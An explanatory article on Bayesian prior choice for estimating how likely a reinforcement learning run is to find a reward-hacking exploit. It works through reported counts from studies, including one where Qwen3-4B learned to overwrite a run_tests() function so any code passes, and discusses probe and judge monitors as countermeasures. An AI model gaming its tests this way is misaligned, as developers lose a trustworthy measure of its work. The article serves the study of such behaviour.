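# Prior choice in Bayesian estimates of the chance that a reinforcement learning run finds an exploit

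## What is being estimated, and how a beta prior works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and each update makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The reward only approximates what the developers want, and sometimes a model can get it without doing the intended task. For example, a language model learning to program may get full marks by tampering with the tests. Such a method is an *exploit*, and researchers usually call the behaviour reward hacking.

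Whether a model finds a particular exploit is partly luck. A *run* is one complete training of a model by a fixed recipe, and among runs that differ only in their random seed, some can end in wholesale cheating while others stay clean. A researcher who has seen one of three runs go wrong will want to know how likely a fourth is to go wrong. A Bayesian estimate starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for that chance chosen before anyone counts the runs. Updating the prior with the counts gives a second distribution, the *posterior*. With hundreds of runs the choice of prior hardly matters, but a single run on even a small language model can occupy several GPUs for hours, and researchers often stop at two, three or ten. With so few runs, the prior can change the estimate considerably.

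### A running case

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a post by Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, reports counts small enough to work through by hand. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with four billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. They used GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each run lasted 200 steps of 256 responses and took about three hours on four GPUs.

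The environment checks each answer by calling a function named run_tests(), and the problem text mentions that name in passing. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), that version overwrites the real one, and a version that does nothing will pass any program. The standard prompt does not describe this loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. During training it discovered the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked about 79% of the time on evaluation problems.

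A run counts as hacked if, in some training step, hacking responses outnumber correct ones. Each set-up had three runs. With no countermeasure, all 3 were hacked. Screening out responses flagged by a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) left 1 of 3 hacked, and screening with a second language model as judge left 2 of 3. With a reward penalty triggered by the probe, 0 of 3 were hacked. Each countermeasure changes the training, so counts from different set-ups should not be added together.

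### What the probability is conditional on

The quantity to estimate is the *per-run exploit probability*, p, the chance that a new run of the same recipe and length finds and adopts the exploit. It depends on the model, the loophole, and several other things that a report of "1 of 3 runs" can easily leave out.

The chance that a run finds an exploit depends first on the model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models the same way, with two seeds each. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents describing the available hacks, then ran RL on programming tasks. Both runs of each of the two Olmo models learned to hack, and no run of the two GPT-OSS models did. Pooling the runs gives 4 of 8, but an estimate of one half would be wrong for every model.

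The chance that a run finds an exploit also depends on the tasks, even when the model and the loophole stay the same. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up to the running case, used ten seeds per experiment. It reports that all 10 unmonitored runs hacked on the hard problem set, while 6 of 10 did on an easier one.

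For the recipe itself, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give a usable definition: the starting policy (the model as it stands before RL), the curriculum, meaning which problems come up and in what order, and the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. They record for each run an *onset*, the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack, and they find that repeated runs of one recipe reach it at different steps. This shows why the length of training has to be part of the definition. If T is the number of steps in a run and R the recipe, then

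$$p_T = P(\text{onset} \le T \mid R),$$

which can only stay level or rise as T grows. A recipe with a typical onset near step 90 has a low p at 50 steps and a high one at 200. Past some length the curve may flatten: when Wong and colleagues continued their easy-problem runs from 400 steps to 800, they saw only minor differences in the hacking rate.

Finally, the literature has no standard rule for deciding that a run has found the exploit. Deng and colleagues require half of the responses to use it. *Steering RL Training* requires only more hacks than correct answers. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems, so a run could meet this rule with somewhat more than a fifth of its responses hacking. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which trained a smaller Qwen model against language-model judges, requires the share of accepted exploits to be at least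 five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row. One of the Olmo runs at the AI Security Institute learned to hack and later stopped. It would count under a rule that includes any run that ever crosses a threshold, but might not under a rule based on the final model.

Some runs collapse, meaning they pass no tests at all, and the estimate depends on how the researcher counts them. *hacktrace* (2026) includes a seed-by-seed table in which one setting has ten runs: seven end as hacking, two as collapsed and one as honest. The count is 7 of 10 if the researcher treats collapsed runs as clean, and 7 of 8 if the researcher drops them. It is 9 of 10 under the rule that Wong and colleagues adopted in 2026, which groups degenerated runs with hacked ones because they regard degeneration as a way of hacking the monitor. All three counts are defensible, so the rule has to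 be fixed before the counting starts. Otherwise the researcher could choose the rule that gives the preferred estimate.

### Why the run is the unit

In the running case, a 200-step run produces 51,200 responses, so three runs produce over 150,000. Treating each response as an observation would give a very narrow interval around the hacking rate but almost no information about p. The responses within a run are not independent, because they all come from one evolving set of weights, and once an early update reinforces a hack, it affects every later response.

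With one countermeasure, a penalty driven by a monitor with 90% accuracy, the average hacking rate ended at 15%, and one run out of three hacked. One run at about 45% and two near zero would give that average, and the paper reports that most runs ended with hacking either fully suppressed or breaking out to 40 to 60%. So 15% probably describes none of the three models. The relevant count for estimating the chance that the next run hacks is 1 of 3.

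A long run without exploitation also counts as only one trial. Lyu and colleagues trained one unmodified policy against a judge known to be exploitable. Only five of 76,800 responses matched any of the exploit patterns they were tracking, and no exploitation followed. As evidence about p, the chance that a run finds an exploit, this result counts as zero exploiting runs out of one.

The hacking rate before training cannot stand in for p either. At 0.09% of responses and 256 responses a step, Qwen3-4B would produce a hack or an attempt about once every four steps, and about eighteen by step 80, even if training changed nothing. Practically every run therefore samples the exploit early. The difference between runs presumably comes from how the updates act on those samples, and Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate can take substantially longer to reach onset.

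Treating runs as the unit helps only if all the runs have the same p and, once p is given, the outcome of one run carries no further information about another. A shared starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) can break the second condition. In the running case, all three runs of a set-up start from the released Qwen3-4B. This is fine if the question is about that model, because the checkpoint is then part of the recipe, but not if the question includes the step that made the checkpoint. Lyu and colleagues prepared their starting policies by fine-tuning on data with planted exploit strings, and 33 of their runs start from only three such policies. If fine-tuning leaves a policy unusually prone to some pattern, exploitation becomes more likely in all eleven of its runs. Lyu and colleagues therefore also score their predictions by checkpoint, which reduces 18 runs with exploitation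 to 9 cases.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each checkpoint starts m runs, and the outcomes of two runs from the same checkpoint have correlation ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twelve runs from three checkpoints, with ρ = 0.5, are worth about five.

### From counts to a posterior

Suppose the runs are independent and share one p. The probability that exactly k of n runs find the exploit is then binomial:

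$$P(k \mid n, p) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With k and n fixed at their observed values, this expression is a function of p called the *likelihood*. It is larger for values of p that make the observed count more probable.

The prior now needs a form. A *beta prior*, written Beta(a, b) with a and b both above zero, has a density proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

on the range from 0 to 1, and its mean is a/(a + b). The convenience of the beta form lies in the exponents. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the powers of p add up, as do the powers of 1 − p, and the product is proportional to

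$$p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+n-k-1}.$$

If k of n runs find an exploit, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior. Each run adds one to a if it was hacked and one to b if it was clean, and the order of the runs doesn't matter. The two parameters therefore behave like counts from imaginary earlier runs, a of them hacked and b clean. Their sum, a + b, is the *prior sample size*.

The posterior mean shows what the imaginary runs do:

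$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n} \;=\; \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b} \;+\; \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}.$$

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed fraction, k/n, with weights proportional to a + b and n. Each of the prior's a + b imaginary runs therefore counts as much as one real run.

A mean alone doesn't show how uncertain p remains after three runs, so an estimate should come with a *posterior interval*, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. The usual 95% interval cuts off 2.5% at each end. For safety questions, a one-sided *upper bound* is often more relevant. This is the value that p lies below with 95% posterior probability. Both the interval and the bound depend on the prior, so the same runs give different limits under a different prior.

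The other useful output is the *predictive probability*, the probability of a future count averaged over the distribution of p. For a single further run it equals the posterior mean. For m further runs, write a′ = a + k and b′ = b + n − k; the probability that j of them find the exploit is

$$P(j \text{ of } m) = \binom{m}{j}\,\frac{B(a'+j,\; b'+m-j)}{B(a',\,b')},$$

where B(x, y) is the beta function, equal to (x − 1)!(y − 1)!/(x + y − 1)! for whole numbers. With the prior's own a and b in place of a′ and b′, the same formula gives the probability of a count before anyone has trained anything, so a researcher can compare it with the count that then turns up.

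### One run out of three

One possible prior for the probe-and-screening recipe, in which 1 of 3 runs hacked, is the uniform prior Beta(1, 1). It is flat over p and is a common choice when someone wants to favour no value in advance. It has mean 0.50 and carries the same weight as two imaginary runs, one hacked and one clean.

The likelihood is 3p(1 − p)². Multiplying it by a flat prior doesn't change its shape, and scaling it to have area 1 gives the density 12p(1 − p)², which is Beta(2, 3). Its mean is 2/5, or 0.40. The weighted average is also 0.40, because the prior mean of 0.50 has weight 2/5 and the observed 1/3 has weight 3/5, so each contributes 0.20.

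After one hack in three runs, the 95% posterior interval for p is 0.07 to 0.81. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.75, and the probability that p exceeds one half is 0.31. The result is therefore compatible with a recipe that produces a hack in one run out of fifteen and with one that does so in four out of five.

The predictive probability that the next run finds the exploit is 0.40. For the next three runs, the chance that none finds it is 0.29 and the chance that all do is 0.11. Treating 0.40 as the true value of p would give 0.22 and 0.06. The predictive probabilities of these two extreme outcomes are higher because p is uncertain, and a recipe with a low p tends to produce several runs in a row that don't find the exploit. One more run also changes the estimate a lot. If the fourth run finds the exploit, the posterior becomes Beta(3, 3) with mean 0.50. If it doesn't, the posterior becomes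 Beta(2, 4) with mean 0.33.

The disputed counting rule changes the estimate even when the prior stays the same. With the uniform prior, the same arithmetic gives the ten runs in the *hacktrace* table a posterior mean of 0.67 when collapsed runs count as clean, 0.80 when the researcher drops them, and 0.83 when they count as hacked.

How much the prior's two imaginary runs matter depends on how many real runs they have to compete with:

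| Runs hacked | Observed fraction | Weight of a prior worth 2 runs | Posterior mean from Beta(1, 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.07 to 0.81 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 17% | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| 33 of 100 | 0.33 | 2% | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.43 |

A colleague who thinks exploits of this kind are rare might prefer Beta(0.2, 1.8), which has mean 0.10 and, like the uniform prior, counts as much as two runs. After 1 exploit in 3 runs, the colleague's posterior mean is 0.24, compared with 0.40 from the uniform prior. After 33 in 100, the means are 0.325 and 0.333. If the colleague treated the prior as worth 30 runs when the evidence supports only two, it would have 91% of the weight in the posterior mean after three real runs.

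## What the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors assume

The uniform prior is one of several that statisticians offer to a researcher who has no outside evidence about p, or would rather not use it. The usual candidates all have the symmetric form Beta(a, a), so that after k exploits in n runs the posterior mean is

$$\frac{k+a}{n+2a}.$$

The priors are all symmetric beta distributions, Beta(a, a), and differ only in a, which is 1 for the uniform prior, 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior, 1/3 for a newer proposal called the neutral prior, and 0 for the Haldane prior. Because of the symmetry, the answer is the same whether the researcher counts exploiting runs or clean ones. For the same reason, all the proper priors have mean 0.5 before any training, so none of the defaults matches the view of a researcher who already believes that exploits are rare.

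### The uniform prior and the rule of succession

Thomas Bayes used the uniform prior in an essay that his friend Richard Price published after Bayes died. He imagined someone throwing a ball onto a level table, where it is equally likely to stop anywhere, then throwing n more and counting the k balls that stop to the left of the first. The position of the first ball corresponds to p, and each later ball to a run.

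Two results follow just from ranking the balls, and Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* uses a proof of this kind. The first ball is as likely to be leftmost as second from the left, and so on through all n + 1 places, so every count k from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). Now throw one more. The n + 1 balls already on the table leave n + 2 gaps, the new ball is equally likely to land in any of them, and k + 1 of the gaps lie to the left of the first ball. The chance that the next ball lands on the left is therefore

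$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which is the *rule of succession*. For 1 of 3 runs it gives the 0.40 worked out above. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who seems to have worked independently of Bayes, made the rule notorious by applying it to the sunrise: after 1,826,213 mornings, the odds on another are 1,826,214 to 1. According to Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, Laplace has perhaps received more ridicule for that statement than for any other.

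On the table, p has a flat distribution because of how the first ball was thrown. No comparable mechanism sets the exploit probabilities of training recipes, so a flat prior for them needs an argument. Price reports that Bayes himself came to doubt whether everyone would find his postulate reasonable. In an explanatory note, Bayes argued that someone who knows nothing about an event has no reason to expect one number of occurrences in n trials more than another. Because the table makes every number equally likely, he concluded that the unknown event's probability could be treated as if the first ball had set it.

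If all counts are equally likely for every n, the prior must be flat. The chance that all n runs find the exploit is the average of pⁿ over the prior. Equally likely counts fix that average at 1/(n + 1) for each n, and those averages together determine a distribution on the range from 0 to 1. A single value of n isn't always enough. With one run, any prior with mean one half makes 0 of 1 and 1 of 1 equally likely. Among symmetric beta priors, two runs are enough to identify the uniform. Zabell gets the same result without mentioning p. If the order of the outcomes carries no information and every count is equally likely, the outcomes have exactly the distribution that the uniform prior gives them.

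Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen are the main modern defenders of the uniform prior. According to Correa Morales and Valencia Cárdenas (2013), in *Laplace Priori Versus Jeffreys Priori*, they argued for it in 2009 from its predictive distribution. They also support it over other non-informative priors in a study of upper limits, *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009). The predictive argument is attractive because it concerns something a researcher can observe. Before three runs, the uniform prior gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 exploiting runs a chance of one quarter each, and anyone can ask whether they would bet at those odds.

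A researcher has to decide which endings are separate outcomes before assuming that every count is equally likely, because the prediction depends on that choice. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) lists this dependence on grouping among the standard criticisms of Laplace's model. Take the *hacktrace* setting with seven hacking runs, two collapsed and one honest. If the prior makes every division of the runs among the three endings equally likely, the chance that an eleventh run hacks is (7 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 0.62. If the researcher merges the collapsed runs with the honest one and uses the uniform prior, the chance is the earlier figure of 0.67. The two priors differ more before any runs, when they give 1/3 and 1/2.

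### Flat on which scale?

The older objection is that a prior flat on one scale is not flat on another. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) argues that vague knowledge of a parameter is also vague knowledge of its logarithm or its reciprocal, so it is unclear why the flat density should go on one of them and not the others.

Exploit discovery has a natural second scale. Suppose that a run lasts 200 steps and that, at each step, a run that has not yet found the exploit has the same chance h of finding it. Then

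$$p = 1-(1-h)^{200}.$$

A researcher who claims to know nothing about h might give h a flat prior between 0 and 1. But p is below 0.5 only if h is below 1 − 0.5^(1/200), which is about 0.0035. Only about 0.35% of the prior weight therefore lies on p below 0.5, and the researcher who professed ignorance is nearly certain that most runs will hack. Changing variables from h to p shows why. The density of p is

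$$\frac{1}{200}\,(1-p)^{\frac{1}{200}-1},$$

which is Beta(1, 1/200): one imaginary hacked run and a two-hundredth of a clean one. After 1 exploit in 3 runs the posterior mean is 0.50, compared with 0.40 from the prior that is flat in p.

With a flat prior on the chance per response, the weight on p below 0.5 falls to about 0.001%, since a run in the running case produces 51,200 responses. With a flat prior on the logarithm of h, from one in a million up to one, it rises to 59%. A constant h is a crude model. It would give discovery times with a standard deviation about as large as their mean, whereas the runs in the running case found the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps. The calculation still shows that the weight a flat prior puts on low values of p depends heavily on the scale on which it is flat.

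Changing the length of training raises the same difficulty. Under the constant-h model, if the prior on p is uniform for 200-step runs, then the prior for 400-step runs of the same recipe puts 29% of its weight below 0.5 and has a mean of 2/3, so a researcher cannot hold a uniform prior for both lengths.

The equal-counts argument is a partial reply. Counts of runs don't depend on the scale used for the parameter, so anyone who accepts equal counts has a reason to put the flat density on p. They still have to decide whether to expect equal counts from the 200-step or the 400-step runs.

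### The Jeffreys prior

The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same prior whichever scale the researcher started from. His rule uses the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the outcome of one observation discriminates between neighbouring values of a parameter. Write x = 1 if a run finds the exploit and x = 0 if it doesn't. The logarithm of the likelihood is

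$$\log L = x\log p+(1-x)\log(1-p),$$

and the Fisher information is the expected value of minus its second derivative. Since x equals 1 with probability p,

$$I(p)=E\!\left[\frac{x}{p^2}+\frac{1-x}{(1-p)^2}\right]=\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the information:

$$\sqrt{I(p)}=p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}.$$

The Jeffreys prior is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Its density is 1/√(p(1 − p)), divided by π so that the area is 1, where p is the chance that a run finds an exploit. The prior counts as one extra run, split evenly between finding an exploit and not finding one.

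The square root makes the rule independent of the scale. Let φ be any smooth relabelling of p, such as h or the log-odds. By the chain rule, the information about φ is I(p) multiplied by (dp/dφ)², so its square root is √I(p) multiplied by |dp/dφ|. Relabelling p as φ multiplies any probability density by the same factor, |dp/dφ|, so applying the rule to φ and converting to p gives the same prior as applying it to p directly. Two researchers who use the rule on the same 200-step runs, one working in p and the other in h, will therefore agree.

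The Jeffreys prior is flat on a different scale, which *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) gives as arcsin(2p − 1). This scale runs from −π/2 to π/2, and the Fisher information is constant on it, so a run is equally informative everywhere on the scale. On the scale of p, the prior density at 0.01 is about five times the density at 0.5.

Invariance covers relabelling but not a change of experiment. Suppose a team trains one run after another and stops at the first that hacks. The number of runs N is now the random quantity, with mean 1/p, and the information becomes

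$$\frac{1}{p^2}+\frac{1/p-1}{(1-p)^2}=\frac{1}{p^2(1-p)}.$$

The Jeffreys prior for this design is proportional to p⁻¹(1 − p)^(−1/2), in effect Beta(0, 1/2). If the third run is the first to hack, the posterior is Beta(1, 2.5), with mean 0.29. A team that had planned three runs from the start and saw the same outcomes with the same recipe would get 0.375 using the Jeffreys prior for its own design. The likelihoods are proportional, so the estimates differ only because the teams had different plans for when to stop. This is hard to accept if the prior is meant to describe beliefs about the recipe, but may be acceptable if the prior is a convention for reporting data and the report gives the stopping rule.

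In *Classifier uncertainty*, Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020) rejected the Jeffreys prior for classifier error rates because it led to implausible U-shaped priors for some of their measures. They chose the uniform prior, but conceded that it adds two imaginary observations, which is usually a questionable assumption with small samples.

Which prior is more accurate depends on the true value of p. Correa Morales and Valencia Cárdenas fixed a true p and averaged the squared distance between the posterior and the true value over the counts that p could produce. The Jeffreys prior did better when p was below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the uniform prior did better in between. With five observations, the Jeffreys prior was better by about 0.012 at p = 0.05, and the uniform prior was better by about the same amount at p = 0.5. By 45 observations, the difference was below 0.001 at every value of p they tested.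 To use this result, a researcher would have to know roughly where p lies, but p is what they are trying to estimate.

### The Haldane prior

The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, takes a to zero. Its density is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)},$$

and it is flat in the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because the derivative of the log-odds with respect to p is exactly this expression. The log-odds run from minus infinity to infinity, and a flat density over an infinite line has infinite area. The prior is therefore *improper*: no constant can scale its area to 1.

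The Haldane prior is appealing because it adds no imaginary runs to the data. If k of n runs find an exploit, the posterior is Beta(k, n − k), and the Bayesian estimate is its mean, the observed fraction k/n. For 1 of 3 runs, the posterior is Beta(1, 2), which is a proper distribution. If k is 0 or n, one parameter stays at zero and the posterior is improper, like the prior, so it gives no interval or bound.

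The Haldane prior has a prior sample size of zero, but proper priors close to it strongly favour values of p near 0 and 1. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) discusses the priors Beta(1/m, 1/m) and gives two possible limits as m grows. One is the Haldane prior, which describes the posteriors that these priors lead to after a mixed result. The other describes the priors themselves, and puts half the probability on p = 0 and half on p = 1. With Beta(0.001, 0.001), the probability that three runs of one recipe give a mixed result is 0.15%, or about one in 670. If a researcher adopts such a prior and then sees 1 of 3, the posterior looks sensible only because the prior put so little probability on middle values that a single mixed result overwhelmed it.

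### Kerman's neutral prior

Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, judged the default priors by the posterior probability that p exceeds the observed fraction k/n. If that probability is far from one half, the prior shifts the estimate up or down, whatever it is called.

His solution comes from an approximation to the median of a beta distribution. The median of Beta(a, b) is close to (a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3), so after k of n the posterior median from a Beta(a, a) prior is about

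$$\frac{k+(a-\tfrac13)}{n+2(a-\tfrac13)}.$$

Setting a = 1/3 reduces the formula to k/n, which is why Kerman calls Beta(1/3, 1/3) *neutral*. By the same formula, the uniform prior has the same effect on the median as adding 4/3 of a run with an exploit rate of 0.5, and the Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding 1/3 of such a run. The Haldane prior has the effect of removing 2/3 of such a run, which moves the median away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

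His main comparison used 1 event in 40 observations. The posterior probability that p exceeds 1/40 was 0.726 with the uniform prior, 0.570 with Jeffreys, 0.508 with the neutral prior and 0.373 with Haldane. The priors still disagree as observations are added if the count of events stays at one. With the uniform prior, the probability that p exceeds the observed rate 1/n rises from 0.593 at n = 3 to a limit of 0.736. At n = 3 the other priors give 0.530 (Jeffreys), 0.505 (neutral) and 0.444 (Haldane), so the four are closer together at the sample sizes of RL experiments than in his example.

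This matters most when a decision depends on whether a posterior probability passes a cutoff. Kerman's example is early drug trials, where a team may call a drug promising if its response rate is likely enough to exceed some threshold. A lab that stopped using a recipe whenever p was more likely than not to exceed its threshold would be in the same position. But centring the posterior on the observed fraction is only desirable if that fraction is reliable, and after three runs it isn't very reliable. The guarantee also doesn't hold when k is 0 or n. Kerman reports a criticism from *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008), which applies to his own proposal, that priors with a parameter below 1, especially one near zero, can affect the posterior too much.

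### What the shapes imply about runs of one recipe

Any Beta(a, a) prior with a below 1 has a U-shaped density that rises without limit near 0 and 1. Under such a prior, runs of the same recipe tend to agree. Averaged over the prior, two runs end the same way with probability (a + 1)/(2a + 1), and three runs give a mixed result (1 or 2 of the 3 find an exploit) with probability 3a/(4a + 2).

| Prior | Flat on the scale of | Weight within 0.1 of either end | Two runs agree | Three runs are mixed |
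|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | p | 20% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | arcsin(2p − 1) | 41% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | no standard scale | 53% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Haldane, limit as a falls to 0 | log-odds | 100% | 1 | 0 |

Exploit discovery would fit this pattern, with p near 0 or 1, if onset varied little between runs compared with the range of training lengths in use. For example, if a recipe's onsets all fall between steps 80 and 100, only a training length inside that window gives a p between 0 and 1. A researcher who picks the length without knowing the onset will usually pick one outside the window, where p is 0 or 1. The value of p is also near 0 for loopholes so obscure that the starting model never samples them.

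Countermeasures are a reason to expect intermediate chances instead. Developers tend to study monitors and penalties that work some of the time, since there is less to learn from one that always fails or always succeeds. Both screening set-ups in the running case gave mixed counts. A researcher may also tune an environment until some seeds hack and others don't, in order to compare them. A prior with most of its weight near 0 and 1 describes recipes selected this way poorly, and even the uniform may be too spread out.

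The existing counts are too few to choose between the prior shapes. In the study by Golechha and colleagues, both runs of each of four models gave the same result. If each model has its own p drawn independently from the prior, the probability of this agreement is 0.20 under the uniform prior and 0.32 under Jeffreys, a ratio of 1.6 in favour of Jeffreys. The four set-ups of the running case, with 3, 1, 2 and 0 hacked runs out of three, have probability 0.0039 under the uniform and 0.0034 under Jeffreys, which slightly favours the uniform. Independence is doubtful in both cases, because the four models come from only two families and all four set-ups train the same model.

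None of these continuous densities can represent a recipe that *always* finds the exploit. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability of p = 1 stays at zero however many runs in a row find it (*From Hume to Jaynes*, 2025). Jeffreys saw the same problem in sampling from finite populations, and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) reports that he suggested setting aside part of the prior mass for the two extreme cases. A researcher might reasonably do the same at p = 1 for a loophole that every run samples and every update rewards, but that prior would be a judgement about the environment rather than a default.

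### How much the choice matters for mixed counts

For counts that include both hacked and clean runs, the posterior means are close:

| Runs hacked | Uniform | Jeffreys | Neutral | Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.412 | 0.400 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.333 | 0.318 | 0.313 | 0.300 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.583 | 0.591 | 0.594 | 0.600 |

The widest gap between the estimates is 0.067, for 1 exploit in 3 runs, and one more run would change the uniform estimate by at least that much. The upper ends of the 95% intervals for 1 of 3 are also close, at 0.81 for the uniform prior, 0.82 for Jeffreys, 0.83 for the neutral prior and 0.84 for Haldane. So when some of a small number of runs find an exploit and others don't, a researcher who only wants an estimate of p or a ceiling on it can use any of the four priors with little effect on the result.

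The lower ends agree less well. They are 0.07, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 in the same order, so a claim that the recipe hacks in at least one run in twenty holds at that level under the uniform prior but fails under the other three. The means also differ more, in relative terms, as the count approaches 0 or n. For 1 of 10 they are 0.167, 0.136, 0.125 and 0.100, so the largest is two thirds higher than the smallest. With 0 of n or n of n, the priors no longer agree.

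## When no run, or every run, finds the exploit

Runs of one recipe often all end the same way. This happened in two of the running case's four set-ups, where 3 of 3 runs hacked with no countermeasure and 0 of 3 did with the probe penalty. It also happened with every model that Golechha and colleagues trained. The default priors disagree most about these unanimous counts. Developers are also especially likely to act on such counts, because a record with no hacks is the obvious evidence that a recipe is safe to use.

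The priors give different estimates because a few runs without the exploit rule out so little. If none of n runs finds the exploit, the likelihood is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises from 0. Three such runs are strong evidence against a p of 0.8, which would produce them less than 1% of the time. But a p of 0.01 would produce them 97% of the time and a p of 0.001 would produce them 99.7% of the time, so the runs barely help distinguish these two values. Their relative posterior probabilities therefore depend almost entirely on the prior.

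### Estimates and bounds

After n clean runs, the posterior mean from a Beta(a, b) prior is

$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}.$$

When none of n runs finds the exploit, the posterior mean under a Beta(a, b) prior is a/(a + b + n). The numerator, a, is the prior's count of imaginary hacked runs, so halving it roughly halves the estimate. The mean is 1/(n + 2) under the uniform prior and 1/(2n + 2) under the Jeffreys prior.

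The uniform prior also gives a simple upper bound. Its posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that p exceeds a value u is (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$u = 1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}.$$

The Jeffreys bound is the 95th percentile of Beta(1/2, n + 1/2). It has no short formula, but spreadsheets have a function for it.

| Runs hacked | Uniform: mean | Uniform: upper bound | Jeffreys: mean | Jeffreys: upper bound |
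|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.200 | 0.527 | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| 0 of 5 | 0.143 | 0.393 | 0.083 | 0.306 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.083 | 0.238 | 0.045 | 0.171 |

As clean runs accumulate, the difference between the uniform and Jeffreys estimates shrinks, but their ratio grows. The uniform mean is 1.6 times the Jeffreys mean after three clean runs and 1.8 times after ten, and the ratio approaches 2 as the number of runs increases. The ratio of the upper bounds rises from 1.2 at three runs to about 1.6 in the limit. Kerman's neutral prior gives lower figures than either, with a mean of 0.091 and an upper bound of about 0.39 after three clean runs. The Haldane prior gives an improper posterior here, and proper priors close to it can make the estimate arbitrarily small. Beta(0.001, 0.001), for example, gives a mean of 0.0003 after three clean runs.

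When every run finds the exploit, the same results hold with hacked and clean runs exchanged. The posterior mean of p is (n + 1)/(n + 2) under the uniform prior and (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) under Jeffreys. The useful limit is a lower bound, the value that p exceeds with 95% posterior probability, which is 0.05^(1/(n+1)) under the uniform prior. After 3 of 3, the uniform prior gives a mean of 0.80 and a lower bound of 0.47, and Jeffreys gives 0.875 and 0.56. All ten unmonitored runs on the hard problem set of Wong and colleagues hacked, which gives a lower bound of 0.76 under the uniform prior and 0.83 under Jeffreys.

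The two unanimous results of the running case are more informative together than apart. If the probe penalty had no effect, both set-ups would share one p. After 3 of 3 runs without the penalty found the exploit, the predictive probability of three clean runs with it would then be 1/35 under the uniform prior and 1/64 under Jeffreys. Three runs on each side are therefore fairly good evidence that the penalty has some effect, but poor evidence of how large the effect is, since p with the penalty could still be close to one half.

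### Forecasts for further runs

A developer who has seen three clean runs may want to know what will happen over the next ten. Under the uniform prior, the chance that m more runs are all clean after n clean ones is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

If none of n = 3 runs finds the exploit, the uniform prior gives a 4/14 chance that the next m = 10 runs all miss it too, so the chance that at least one finds it is 71%. The Jeffreys prior gives 50%. Treating the uniform prior's posterior mean of 0.20 as the true p would give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, which is too high because it ignores the uncertainty in p.

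The formula implies that after any number n of clean runs, the chance that the next n + 1 are all clean is exactly one half. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan on a case where 100 instances have all gone one way and 1,000 remain. The odds are then 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. De Morgan thought this was "at variance with all our notions", and explained that people usually bring other knowledge to such questions.

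The pessimism may or may not be reasonable for training runs. If three clean runs are all anyone knows about a recipe, a 71% chance that at least one of the next ten will find the exploit is hard to call absurd. A developer who finds it absurd probably has other evidence, which a uniform prior leaves out.

### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has had no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval after n patients without an event as 3/n, for n above 30.

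*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (2010) derives this *rule of three* as follows. If each run has probability p of finding an exploit, n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the p at which this probability falls to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

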